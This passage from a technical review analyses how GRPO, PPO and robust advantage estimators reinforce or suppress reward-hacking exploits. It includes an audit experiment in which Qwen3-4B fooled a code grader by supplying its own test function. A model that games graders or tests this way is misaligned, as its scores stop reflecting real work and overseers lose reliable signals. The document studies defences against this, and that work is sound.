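| Exploit | n/a | +1.93 | +2.64 | +2.65 |

An exploit that scores 10 gets an advantage of 2.64 instead of 8.4, and raising its score to a million barely increases that advantage. But the exploit already has nearly the largest weight any response can have. The gap between the best and worst honest responses also shrinks from 3.0 to 0.19, so the policy learns very little about which honest responses are better.

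In *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured this flattening on saved reward-model scores. They shifted one reward in each group of 16 responses by up to 16 standard deviations. The divisor grew 28-fold, and the differences among the other responses shrank to 3.5% of their original size. They propose a bounded alternative, one of several estimators designed to resist outliers.

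Standardization can also undo much of the benefit of a cap. Capping rewards at 1 cut the exploit's advantage from 8.4 to 0.525 before standardization, but only from 2.64 to 1.93 after it. Without standardization, the cap increases the number of simple updates, as in the original example, before the exploit makes up more than 90% of responses from 5 to 91. With standardization, the increase is only from 18 to 21. As the policy concentrates on a few high-scoring responses, the standard deviation falls, and dividing by it makes the remaining differences large again.

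The limit applies to penalties too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, studied training in which a reliable but resource-intensive check audits some of the responses that passed a less intensive one. One approach audits at random and gives each caught exploit an extra-large penalty to make up for those it missed. In their setup, a caught exploit got a reward of −5.94, compared with 1.2 for passing. Standardization limits the effect of that penalty and pushes up every other response in the group, including the exploits that escaped. In a group of four exploits and four failures, the average advantage of an exploit works out to +0.03 with random auditing, compared with −0.94 if every passing response were audited and +0.94 if none were.

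### When a tiny lead gets full weight

Standardization shrinks large reward differences, but it also enlarges small ones. Suppose all eight responses to a prompt fail, but one receives a formatting bonus of 0.001. Its standardized advantage is 2.65, slightly more than that of the exploit that scored 10. Making the bonus ten times smaller would not change this advantage, because the standard deviation would also be ten times smaller.

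*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) found this problem in language-model agents that rarely succeeded at their tasks and got a small extra reward for their predictions. In groups where every attempt failed, only the extra reward differed between attempts. GRPO scaled these differences up to the size of normal advantages, and training collapsed. According to *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026), either removing the division or discarding those groups can prevent this collapse. The same paper also describes work in which a length penalty on wrong answers made GRPO collapse.

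Similar problems arise when rewards are continuous. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to a group with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The quality gap is ten times larger in the first group, but both groups get the same standardized advantages. When the researchers instead subtracted the mean and multiplied by a fixed factor, the reward rose faster and peaked higher. But this was the proxy reward, so the result doesn't establish that the answers were better. *CUA-Gym* (2026), a project that trains agents to operate computers, also leaves out the division by the standard deviation, to avoid amplifying noise when nearly all attempts at a task get the same reward.

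*GARDO* provides more direct evidence about reward hacking. It reports that removing the division helped reduce it in image generators, because tiny differences in reward no longer had a large influence. With a learned reward model, many of those differences are probably error.

### Pass-or-fail rewards

With pass-or-fail rewards, the advantage depends only on how many responses in the group passed. Suppose a share $p$ earned 1 and the rest earned 0. The mean is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so a success gets

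$$\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

and a failure gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives these formulas and points out that GRPO therefore reinforces successes most strongly when they are rare and penalizes failures most strongly when they are rare.

For the group as a whole, however, Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the update equals $\sigma$ times the difference between the average direction that favors the group's successes and the average direction that favors its failures. Without division by $\sigma$, the multiplier is $\sigma^2$. The table applies these formulas to a group of 16.

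| Successes | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure | Group's multiplier | Multiplier without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

A lone success gets the largest possible advantage, 3.87. Dividing by the standard deviation raises its group's influence from about a quarter of an evenly split group's to about half. This helps a policy learn a rare exploit just as much as a rare legitimate discovery. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, go further and deliberately give rare high-scoring responses extra weight.

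The last row shows a later stage of the same problem. If 15 responses pass by using an exploit and the only honest attempt fails, the honest attempt gets an advantage of −3.87. Once all 16 use the exploit, every advantage is zero, so the group doesn't reinforce or discourage the exploit.

Dividing by the standard deviation also weakens GRPO's KL penalty, because the division applies only to the reward. For pass-or-fail rewards, the standard deviation is never more than 0.5, so this is equivalent to at least halving $\beta$. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million exploit, halving $\beta$ was enough to raise the exploit from 2.2% of responses to nearly all of them. Mroueh proves that in an idealized version of GRPO with a KL penalty, the success rate settles above its starting value. The proof uses only the reward, so it covers exploits that pass the check as well as correct answers.

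*Audit Where Hacks Pay* tested whether exploits do the most damage where few other responses pass. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a grader that the model could fool by supplying its own test function. At the start, 24% of responses did this. The audits covered up to a third of passing responses and gave caught exploits a lower reward than ordinary failures. When the audits began with the groups that had the fewest passes, exploits nearly disappeared within about ten steps in all three runs. When the groups were audited in random order, with the same penalty and budget rule, exploits still made up 36% to 52% of responses near the end of training. The targeted audits also used about half as many checks. This fits the formula for rare successes, though exploits may also have made up a larger share of the passes in groups with few passes, so that audits there caught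 more exploits per check.

### Dropping the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), which subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. They argue that rewards for very easy and very hard questions have small standard deviations, so dividing by them gives those questions more weight than they have in the original objective of maximizing average reward. They call this a question-level difficulty bias.

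Dr. GRPO also stops dividing each response's loss by its length. That division spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over all its tokens, so a long wrong answer gets a weaker penalty per token than a short one. In experiments on math problems, Dr. GRPO kept accuracy about the same and made wrong answers substantially shorter. Because it removes both divisions at once, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

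Bay and Yearick isolated the effect of the division in a simulation with 6,000 prompts, each with its own one-parameter policy. The starting success rates came from a real set of math problems. After 150 steps with groups of eight, the average success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts was 99% with the division and 88% without it. The best possible outcome in both versions is to solve every prompt, so the division changes how quickly different prompts improve rather than where training ends up. A real model shares its parameters across prompts, so what it learns first can affect what it learns later.

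Experiments with language models have mostly found small differences:

- *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the company Mistral AI, compared standardization within a group, standardization within a minibatch, and no standardization. Neither test performance nor the growth in response length differed significantly.
- Khatri and colleagues compared group, batch and no division in their large scaling study. They chose the batch's standard deviation because it was marginally better.
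- Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on math problems. On easy problems the rewards soon became nearly identical, and dividing by their small standard deviation made training unstable. On hard problems the division made little difference. The best combination was to subtract the group's mean and divide by the batch's standard deviation.

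These experiments used math problems with checkable answers, where no response can score much higher than an ordinary correct one, so they are weak evidence about how each scheme affects unusually high rewards.

Dividing by the batch's standard deviation did best in two of these comparisons but, judging by the arithmetic, it gives much less protection against an extreme score than dividing by the group's. Suppose the eight responses from the original example are part of a batch of 128 prompts with eight responses each, and on every other prompt the honest rewards run from 0.1 to 0.8. With the group's standard deviation, the exploit's advantage is 2.64, and the best honest response on each of the other prompts has an advantage of 1.53. With the group's mean and the batch's standard deviation, those advantages are about 23 and 0.97. The exploit's advantage is then 24 times as large, the same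 ratio as with no division at all.

Liu, Liu and colleagues cite a counterargument from REINFORCE++, which standardizes over the batch, that too much optimization within a single prompt can itself lead to reward hacking, especially when the responses are very similar. The safer scheme therefore depends on the kind of exploit. Dividing by the group's standard deviation restrains a response that scores far higher than the others, but it magnifies one that scores slightly higher on a prompt where the rest are nearly tied. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation does the reverse.

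### PPO's clip limits something else

PPO's clip on the probability ratio sounds like a limit on advantages, but it leaves them unchanged. Let $\rho$ be a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the batch. PPO maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is usually 0.2. For a positive advantage this equals $A\min(\rho,\,1+\varepsilon)$. Once the token has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further gains nothing, and its gradient is zero. For a negative advantage the expression equals $A\max(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon)$, so the push downward stops once the token has become 20% less likely.

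An advantage of 8 and an advantage of 1 thus have the same stopping point, but the larger one produces a gradient eight times as large before reaching it. The clip also can't affect the first update on a batch, because $\rho$ is exactly 1 then, so it does nothing if training makes only one update per batch. In later updates, it only removes the token's own gradient once its probability has moved past the limit. A large step can still overshoot the limit, and updates to other tokens can carry the probability past it.

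The limit also resets with each batch. At a factor of 1.2 per batch, a token's probability can rise from 0.1% to 10% in about 26 batches, since $1.2^{26}$ is about 114. The limit therefore slows an exploit that keeps earning a positive advantage, but the exploit can still come to dominate the policy's outputs.

Because the limit is a ratio, it allows rare tokens only small absolute changes. In one batch, a token with a probability of 50% can rise by 10 percentage points, but a token with a probability of 0.1% can rise by only 0.02 points. This slows both rare exploits and discoveries. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raises the upper limit to 1.28 to encourage exploration, which lets a token climb faster, from 0.1% to 10% in about 19 batches. *Tricks or Traps?* found that with the limit at 1.2, the clip mostly affected words such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which often begin a new line of reasoning.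 Raising the limit improved accuracy in models that had already been through instruction training, but had little effect or did harm in base models, where the clip applied to only about 0.3% of tokens.

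## Trimmed, median and other robust estimators

A single extreme score can distort both the average and the standard deviation of a group. Robust estimators are substitutes that hardly change when a few values are extreme. In policy training, they mostly protect the advantages of honest responses from this distortion. The exploit usually keeps a large positive advantage, and the protection fails once exploits become common.

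### Estimating an average from extreme values

*Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) studies the multi-armed bandit, a simple learning problem. An agent repeatedly chooses among several actions, and each action gives random rewards from its own unknown distribution. The agent's regret is the total reward it loses, on average, by not always choosing the action with the highest average reward.

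The agent has to estimate each action's average reward, and when rewards have heavy tails, the ordinary average of past rewards can be far off. Suppose the rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and the agent wants at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of overestimating an action's average by more than 0.5. The standard guarantee for an ordinary average requires about 4,000 observations, while the best of the three robust estimators examined requires about 110.

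The truncated mean counts every reward above a threshold as zero. The threshold rises with the number of observations, so a reward too large to count early on would count later.

The median of means splits the rewards into blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of those averages. In the eight-response example, blocks of two average 0.15, 0.35, 0.55 and 5.35, and the median of these is 0.45. The method dates from 1983, and its accuracy is within a constant factor of the best possible, according to *Data-Driven Upper Confidence Bounds with Near-Optimal Regret for Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2024).

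A third approach limits how hard each value can pull on the estimate. The ordinary average is the number $m$ at which the deviations $r_i - m$ add up to zero. Estimators of this type instead solve

$$\sum_i \psi(r_i - m) = 0$$

where $\psi$ flattens for large deviations. In the classic version by the statistician Peter Huber, $\psi$ cuts every deviation off at $\pm c$. With $c = 1$, the eight responses have a center of 0.54, and it would still be 0.54 if the exploit scored a million. The estimator that needed only 110 observations, due to Olivier Catoni, uses a function that grows no faster than a logarithm.

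With any of these estimators, a finite variance is enough to keep regret growing only logarithmically with the number of rounds $n$, as it does when rewards are bounded. If the variance is infinite but the average of $|r|^{1+\varepsilon}$ is at most $u$ for some $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, the truncated mean guarantees

$$\text{regret} \le \sum_{i:\,\Delta_i>0} \left( 8\left(\frac{4u}{\Delta_i}\right)^{1/\varepsilon}\log n + 5\Delta_i \right)$$

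where $\Delta_i$ is how far action $i$ falls short of the best one. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, halving the gap between two actions roughly quadruples the cost of telling them apart. Bubeck and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence on the gap.

This guarantee covers the rewards the agent observes, which in this setting are the true rewards. With a flawed proxy, a robust estimator would help the agent find the action with the highest average proxy reward. Suppose a fault makes one action give a reward of 1,000 once in a hundred tries and nothing otherwise, while an unaffected action always gives 1. The faulty action averages 10, so an agent with any of these estimators would eventually settle on it. The proofs also assume that the rewards for each action are independent draws from a fixed distribution.

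### Heavy tails in PPO

Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021), in *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, trained agents with PPO on eight simulated robot-control tasks and found that the gradients became more heavy-tailed as training went on. At the first update on each batch, the heavy tails came only from the advantages, and they disappeared when the researchers divided each gradient by its advantage.

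Almost all the extreme advantages were negative, while positive advantages stayed light-tailed. This is probably because the value function overestimated some actions, whose actual results then fell far below the estimates. Clipping the negative advantages, with a threshold tuned for each task, improved performance on five of the eight tasks.

In later updates on the same batch, the probability ratios became a second source of extreme values, which PPO's clipping mostly counteracts. Garg and colleagues replaced three kinds of clipping in PPO with a version of the median of means. They split each batch into blocks, computed a gradient for each block, and took the point with the smallest total distance to those gradients. On seven tasks, this method did much better than PPO without clipping and about as well as standard PPO.

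These results show that robust estimators can stabilize training. They reveal little about exploits, because the reward was the researchers' actual goal and the outliers were unexpectedly bad outcomes.

### Small groups

In GRPO, the baseline can be wrong even when every reward is accurate. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, split the advantage into two parts, where $\mu$ is the policy's true average reward on the prompt and $b$ is the group's average:

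$$r - b = (r - \mu) + (\mu - b)$$

About half of all groups score below the policy's true average by chance, which makes the second part positive and inflates every advantage in the group. The honest rewards in the eight-response example have a standard deviation of 0.2, so the average of four such responses typically differs from the true average by 0.1, and the average of 64 by 0.025.

Over many groups, inflated and deflated advantages cancel out. The researchers argue that the inflated ones do more harm, because they commit the policy too early to mediocre responses. With graded rewards, a wrong response can get a positive advantage if it scores above its group's average. In one of their examples, a wrong response scored −1 in a group that averaged −1.125, so its advantage was +0.125. In one batch from early in a GRPO run, 18% of responses were failures with positive advantages.

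Their method, CoRPO, never lets the baseline fall below the lowest score that counts as correct. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to judge solutions to coding problems. CoRPO lowered the model's average accuracy on coding from 67.1% to 65.5% and raised it on math, which the model hadn't trained on, from 60.2% to 61.7%. When they trained on math instead, the gain on coding was only 0.2 points. However, CoRPO can only raise a baseline, and an exploit already raises it. In the eight-response example the average is 1.6, so a minimum of 0.5 would not change the baseline.

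Kim's MC-GRPO deals with the same noise by using a median. It works as follows:

1. Sample one more response than usual, so that the group has an odd number.
2. Subtract the group's median reward from each reward.
3. Divide by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance between the rewards and their median, plus a small constant $\epsilon$.
4. Leave the median response out of the update, since its advantage is zero.

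Kim trained Qwen3-1.7B on grade-school math problems and added a control that also sampled an extra response but kept the average as its baseline. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

| Responses used per prompt | GRPO | GRPO with an extra response | MC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.9 | 79.7 | 83.5 |
| 4 | 81.3 | 80.4 | 84.0 |
| 8 | 84.5 | 83.3 | 84.6 |

The extra response therefore doesn't explain the gains, which are large for small groups and nearly vanish for groups of eight. (Kim's tables are inconsistent about whether the MC-GRPO run in the first row sampled three responses or four.) On four other combinations of model and dataset, MC-GRPO with two responses added 1.4 to 4.6 points. In all these experiments, it took 6% to 26% more training time.

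The rewards for correctness were 0 for a wrong answer, 2 for a correct one and, on one dataset, 1.5 for a correct answer in a different format. An unusually high reward in a group therefore usually went to a correct answer among wrong ones. Kim notes that the method may not help with learned reward models.

Such rewards can also reduce the divisor to $\epsilon$, because the median absolute deviation is zero when more than half of a group's rewards are identical. This always happens in a group of three with pass-or-fail rewards. If one response's reward differs from the other two, the size of its advantage depends on $\epsilon$, and the other two responses get an advantage of zero. The control doesn't separate the effect of this divisor from the effect of the median.

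### The eight responses with a median baseline

In the eight-response example, the median reward is 0.45 and the median absolute deviation is 0.20. The table compares the original advantages with three alternatives.

| Response | Average as baseline | Median as baseline | Median, divided by 0.20 | Top response dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, 0.1 | −1.5 | −0.35 | −1.75 | −0.3 |
| Honest, 0.2 | −1.4 | −0.25 | −1.25 | −0.2 |
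| Honest, 0.3 | −1.3 | −0.15 | −0.75 | −0.1 |
| Honest, 0.4 | −1.2 | −0.05 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Honest, 0.5 | −1.1 | +0.05 | +0.25 | +0.1 |
| Honest, 0.6 | −1.0 | +0.15 | +0.75 | +0.2 |
| Honest, 0.7 | −0.9 | +0.25 | +1.25 | +0.3 |
| Exploit, 10 | +8.4 | +9.55 | +47.75 | none |

Subtracting the median gives the honest responses sensible advantages again, but it raises the exploit's advantage from 8.4 to 9.55. Then dividing by the median absolute deviation raises it to about 48, which is 18 times its advantage under GRPO. This happens because the exploit's reward increases the standard deviation, which limits its advantage under GRPO, but barely changes the median absolute deviation.

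In the simple update from the original example, changing the baseline makes no difference, because rescaling the probabilities to sum to one cancels any constant subtracted from all eight advantages. The exploit still makes up more than 90% of responses after five updates, or after one if the advantages are also divided by 0.20.

Dropping the top response is the only option in the table that doesn't reinforce the exploit. But in a group without an exploit, it discards the best honest response, such as the 64-fold speedup in the CUDA experiments. It also removes only one response per group. If 5% of a policy's responses are exploits, about 6% of groups of eight contain at least two, and if 12.5% are, about 26% do. In a group with two, the remaining exploit keeps an advantage of more than 8.

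### Why a robust center is not enough

Li and colleagues, who measured how one outlier flattens the advantages of the other responses, prove that a better baseline alone can't solve this problem. The advantage has the form $(r - m)/d$, where all responses in the group share the center $m$ and the divisor $d$. If one reward grows without limit while $m$ stays fixed and $d$ stays bounded, as with the median absolute deviation, the outlier's advantage also grows without limit. If $d$ instead grows fast enough to keep that advantage bounded, as with the standard deviation, the advantages of all the other responses shrink to zero.

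Their method, RoVR-GSPO, avoids the dilemma by shrinking large deviations before dividing:

$$\chi(u) = \frac{u}{\sqrt{1+(u/\kappa)^2}}, \qquad u = r - m$$

Small deviations hardly change, and large ones level off at $\kappa$. The divisor is then the root mean square of these shrunken deviations.

To find the center, the method splits the group into blocks, computes a Huber-type center for each, and takes their median. For normally distributed block centers, the variance of a median is 57% higher than that of an average, and a correction then reduces this excess to about 7%. The method builds on GSPO, a variant of GRPO that clips one probability ratio per response instead of one per token. As a separate change, it also makes the calculation of that ratio robust.

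The contamination test described earlier used 5,000 saved groups and compared three methods. The table gives the median results for the largest shift, 16 standard deviations.

| Method | Growth of the divisor | Differences among the other responses that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 27.4 times | 3.6% |
| Robust center only | 28.2 times | 3.5% |
| Robust center and shrunken deviations | 1.9 times | 52% |

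The robust center worked, since it moved by only 0.06 standard deviations while the ordinary average moved by 1. But without the shrinking step, the robust center preserved no more of the useful differences than GRPO did. The test was extreme because it used the standard deviation of rewards across all prompts, which was about seven times the spread within a typical group.

These measurements cover only the honest responses. RoVR-GSPO limits the outlier's own advantage to $\sqrt{G}$, or 4 for a group of 16, which is slightly above GRPO's limit of 3.87. With $\kappa = 1$ and the typical spread in these groups, an extreme outlier would get about 3.4. In the eight-response example, with the median as the center, the honest advantages run from −0.83 to +0.61 and the exploit gets 2.50, compared with 2.64 under GRPO. The policy therefore learns more from its honest responses than it does under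 GRPO, but the exploit is reinforced almost as strongly.

In training, RoVR-GSPO did better than GSPO in all 20 comparisons, across two models, two kinds of reward and five math benchmarks. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the average gain was 2.1 points when the reward came from checking the answer and 4.0 points when it came from a learned reward model. The larger gain with the less reliable reward is encouraging, but the changes to the advantages alone added only 1.0 point with the learned reward, compared with 2.2 points for the changes to the probability ratio, which don't involve rewards.

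*Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method from the same group, which used a robust center but kept the ordinary standard deviation. The group added heavy-tailed random noise to the rewards during training. On a 40-problem competition benchmark, the method raised a small model's accuracy from 22.5% to 32.5%, a difference of four problems. On 500 other problems, the gain was 0.6 points for that model and zero for a larger one. Random noise is easier to withstand than an exploit, because it doesn't consistently favor any kind of response and the policy can't learn to produce it.

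### When exploits become the majority

Robust estimators treat the majority of a group as normal, but responses that use a successful exploit eventually become the majority. Suppose five of the eight responses are exploits that score 10, and the three honest ones score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The median is now 10, so the exploits get advantages of zero and the honest responses get −9.7, −9.5 and −9.3. The median absolute deviation is zero, so dividing by it would make those penalties enormous. A filter that discards the responses farthest from the median would discard the honest ones.

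If 10% of a policy's responses are exploits, only 0.04% of groups of eight contain five or more exploits. That share rises to 2.7% when 25% of responses are exploits, 36% at 50%, and 89% at 75%. The median therefore works as intended while exploits are rare, but it also gives them large positive advantages, which helps them become common.

The median of means can fail much sooner, because a single exploit can distort the mean of a whole block. In a simulation of 128 values in eight blocks, Li and colleagues shifted 16 values upward by 8. With two shifted values in each block, the median of means was off by about 1.0, as much as an ordinary average, while RoVR's center was off by 0.27. When all the shifted values were in one block, both methods were off by only 0.12. Exploits would normally be spread throughout a group, which is the harder case for the median of means.

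### Guarantees that depend on a corruption budget

Another line of research assumes that an adversary tampers with the rewards. The adversary may see what the agent does and choose the errors accordingly, so they can resemble an exploit more closely than random noise does. The guarantees depend on a limit to the total amount of tampering.

Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm for problems with a limited number of states and actions. Apart from constants and logarithms, its regret over $T$ episodes is at most

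$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{\Delta},\ \sqrt{T}\right\} + C$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best and second-best policies and $C$ is the total corruption, which the algorithm doesn't need to know. Suppose an agent trains for 10,000 episodes and can earn at most 1 in each. If 50 episodes have errors of size 1, the bound is at most about 150. If the agent learns an exploit and uses it in half of all episodes, $C$ is 5,000, and the bound allows the agent to lose half of everything it could have earned.

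A better algorithm can't remove this dependence. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) cites a lower bound on regret that grows in proportion to $C$ for a related bandit problem. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) guarantees that average regret per episode will approach zero, but only if total corruption grows more slowly than the number of episodes. A policy that keeps using an exploit violates that condition.

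In *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) allow an adversary to corrupt a fixed fraction $\varepsilon$ of all episodes. If true rewards average between 0 and 1, they prove that every algorithm has at least a one-in-four chance, in some environment, of losing a fraction $\varepsilon/2$ of the highest possible return. The proof uses two environments, chosen so that no single policy does well in both, and an adversary that makes one look like the other. A reward flaw has the same effect, because an exploit that always scores 10 produces the same scores as a response that deserves 10.

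They also prove that bounding the corrupted rewards limits the loss of an ordinary policy-gradient method to an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. For unbounded corruption, they add a filter that finds the direction in which the gradients of individual episodes vary most and removes episodes far out along it. The loss is then at most proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, provided that the corrupted fraction of each batch stays below a fixed limit.

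In experiments on simulated robots, an attacker reversed the rewards in 1% of episodes and multiplied them by up to 64. The ordinary method failed completely, while the filtered one did about as well as without an attack. In a demonstration with a multiplier of 100 and no filter, a robot meant to run forward learned to run backward. On the hardest task, the filter caught more of the corrupted episodes when the rewards were more extreme, and small distortions did little harm even without it. The attacker corrupted the same 1% of episodes throughout training, whereas in reward hacking the share of episodes with exploits grows as the policy learns to produce them.

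### Did anyone measure reward hacking?

None of these experiments measured reward hacking, which would require tracking a proxy reward and a true reward as the policy learns to exploit the difference. The robot experiments came close, because they trained agents on corrupted rewards and evaluated them on the real task, but the rewards had no flaw that the agents could learn to exploit. RoVR-GSPO's runs with a learned reward model separately measured accuracy on math tests, but the published results don't show whether accuracy ever fell while the reward kept rising. The researchers caution that robust estimators can reduce the effect of isolated scoring errors but can't guarantee that the reward model is valid.

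Ono and colleagues do target reward hacking, and they identify another limit of robust methods. A common robust method optimizes for the worst case among all plausible reward models. This does nothing when applied to the total advantage of a group, because GRPO's advantages within a group add up to zero under any reward model. They therefore examine the worst case for each response separately.

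## Penalizing tokens with disproportionate advantage

Most of the methods so far leave an exploit with a positive advantage, so each update still makes it more likely. *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF*, a blog post, proposes a method of the same name (GAA) that reverses the update. GAA makes a token more likely if it is slightly better than what the policy usually writes, but less likely if it is much better. The reasoning is that good text depends on many words working together, so when a single word raises the reward enormously, the reward is probably flawed.

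### How the penalty works

GAA builds on PPO, whose value function $V$ predicts the final reward from an unfinished response. It adds four steps:

1. At each position, record the token with the highest probability (the greedy token) and that probability, $p$. The policy still samples its tokens as usual.
2. Estimate the greedy token's advantage as the change it would cause in the predicted reward, $V(\text{text} + \text{greedy token}) - V(\text{text})$.
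3. Subtract the sampled token's advantage, and express the difference in standard deviations of the sampled advantages. Call the result $z$.
4. Update the parameters $\phi$ with two gradients, one for the sampled token and one for the greedy token:

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + a\,\nabla J_{\text{sampled}} + b\,\nabla J_{\text{greedy}}$$

The weights are

$$a = (1-p)(1+z) + p\,(1-z)^{10}, \qquad b = -(1-p)\,z - p\left(1-(1-z)^{10}\right)$$

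When $z$ is 0, $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0, which gives ordinary PPO. As $z$ rises, $b$ becomes negative and penalizes the greedy token.

The penalty has a gentle part, which grows in proportion to $z$ and matters most when $p$ is small, and a steep part, which matters most when $p$ is large. At $z = 0.1$, the gentle part alone would set $b$ to −0.1, and the steep part alone would set it to −0.65. The steep part compensates for the greedy token's average lead shrinking as training succeeds and $p$ rises. If the greedy token is worth $D$ more than every other token, its average lead over a sampled token is $D(1-p)$, because the policy samples the greedy token a fraction $p$ of the time. A lead of a given size is therefore more unusual when $p$ is high.

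The weight $a$ on the ordinary update can rise to 2 when $p$ is low. This restores some of the learning that the penalty removes from parameters the two tokens share. The weight falls to 0 as the policy concentrates its probability on a single token.

These formulas only make sense over a limited range. According to the post, $b$ should be zero or negative, but at $z = 2.5$ and $p = 0.5$ the tenth power makes $b$ about +27, which would greatly reward the token GAA is supposed to discourage. In practice GAA multiplies $p$ and $z$ by adjustable constants that the published formulas omit, and those constants would have to keep $z$ in range.

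GAA also uses the most probable token as a stand-in for the most valuable one, because finding the most valuable token would require running the value function on every token in the vocabulary, about 50,000 for GPT-2. As a result, GAA reinforces an exploit like any other high-scoring token while the exploit is still rare, and penalizes it only once it has become the policy's most probable token.

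Legitimate tokens can also have a much larger advantage than the alternatives. After "7 × 8 =", "56" is far better than any other token, so GAA would penalize it. Ono and colleagues blame advantages with the wrong sign rather than large ones.

### Reversing an exploit or slowing it

Whether GAA changes where training ends up or only how fast it gets there depends on how the two gradients add up. Suppose an exploit is the greedy token, it is worth $D$ more than every other token, and $a$ and $b$ are the same for the whole batch. The ordinary gradient averages out to $Dp\,\nabla\log p$. The greedy token's advantage is $D(1-p)$, so the total is

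$$D\,\big[\,a\,p + b\,(1-p)\,\big]\,\nabla \log p$$

Substituting the weights turns the bracket into

$$z\,(1-p)(2p-1) + p\,(1-z)^{10}$$

For $z$ between about 0.5 and 1, the last term is negligible, and the sign depends on whether $p$ is above one half. The table shows the weights at $z = 0.5$ and the resulting push on the exploit, as a multiple of the push under ordinary PPO.

| Probability of the exploit | $a$ | $b$ | Push on the exploit (PPO = 1) |
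|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.35 | −0.55 | −3.6 |
| 30% | 1.05 | −0.65 | −0.47 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.45 | −0.85 | +0.09 |
| 90% | 0.15 | −0.95 | +0.05 |

Below 50%, GAA pushes the exploit down until some other token becomes the greedy one. The penalty then stops, and ordinary training lifts the exploit again. The exploit could hover around that level indefinitely, which would change where training ends up. Above 50%, the exploit keeps growing at less than a tenth of its usual speed, an effect that a lower learning rate could also produce.

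This simplified calculation assumes one position and an exact value function. If each sampled token gets its own $a$ and $b$, the turning point drops below 40%.

### A bonus for "Nietzsche"

The post's author tested GAA on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. In the imagined setting, a philosophy course collects preference data for a chatbot from a club of Nietzsche enthusiasts. A small classifier rewarded each response according to its sentiment, usually with a score between −0.5 and 0.5, but any response containing "Nietzsche" got a reward of 1. The author ran GAA and ordinary PPO 50 times each, always with the prompt "Of the existential philosophers,". GAA's settings had been tuned on a different prompt and bonus word.

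After training, the word appeared in 26% of the GAA policies' responses and 85% of the PPO policies' responses. Without the bonus, the two groups' classifier scores differed by 0.002, with a margin of error of 0.025. The author concluded that GAA can reduce reward hacking without sacrificing performance.

The difference in word use is large, but GAA may only have delayed the exploitation. The average reward in the GAA runs stayed below 0.5 for most of training and then rose above it near the end, so exploitation was still increasing when training stopped. The GAA policies had also moved much less in KL divergence. A lower learning rate or a stronger KL penalty could have produced the same pattern, and the experiment included neither as a control. Comparing how often the word appeared at equal KL divergence would have been more informative.

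Even the period below 0.5 may have included exploitation. The author chose that threshold because it is the most an honest policy can earn, but a policy that writes neutral text and mentions Nietzsche half the time also averages 0.5. The 26% figure could likewise come from 50 policies that each used the word sometimes or from 13 that always used it.

The sentiment score couldn't have shown that GAA prevented any harm, because a sentence about Nietzsche can be as positive as any other. The policies that used the exploit in 85% of responses scored as well as the rest. The author suspects that a human judge would have disliked the repetition and marked the PPO policies down, but didn't add a repetition penalty because doing so after seeing the results would have compromised the experiment.

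Readers of *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* raised further objections. One pointed out that the test favored the method, because the exploit was a single token and GAA penalizes a single token at each position. With two bonus words, it could penalize only one at a time. The same reader suggested the more realistic gold-model setup of Gao and colleagues. Another asked whether the advantage calculation was sound, since PPO normally takes later rewards into account but GAA compares two neighboring predictions.

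GAA also made training take 1.5 to 2.4 times as long for responses of 4 to 32 tokens, because it needs an extra pass through the model and an extra gradient.

### Are exploits sharp peaks?

GAA rests on the broader idea that an exploit is a sharp peak in reward. A policy that exploits a flaw earns far more than slightly different policies, whereas an honest policy can change a little and still do about as well. If this is right, training could avoid exploits by avoiding sharp peaks, without looking at individual tokens.

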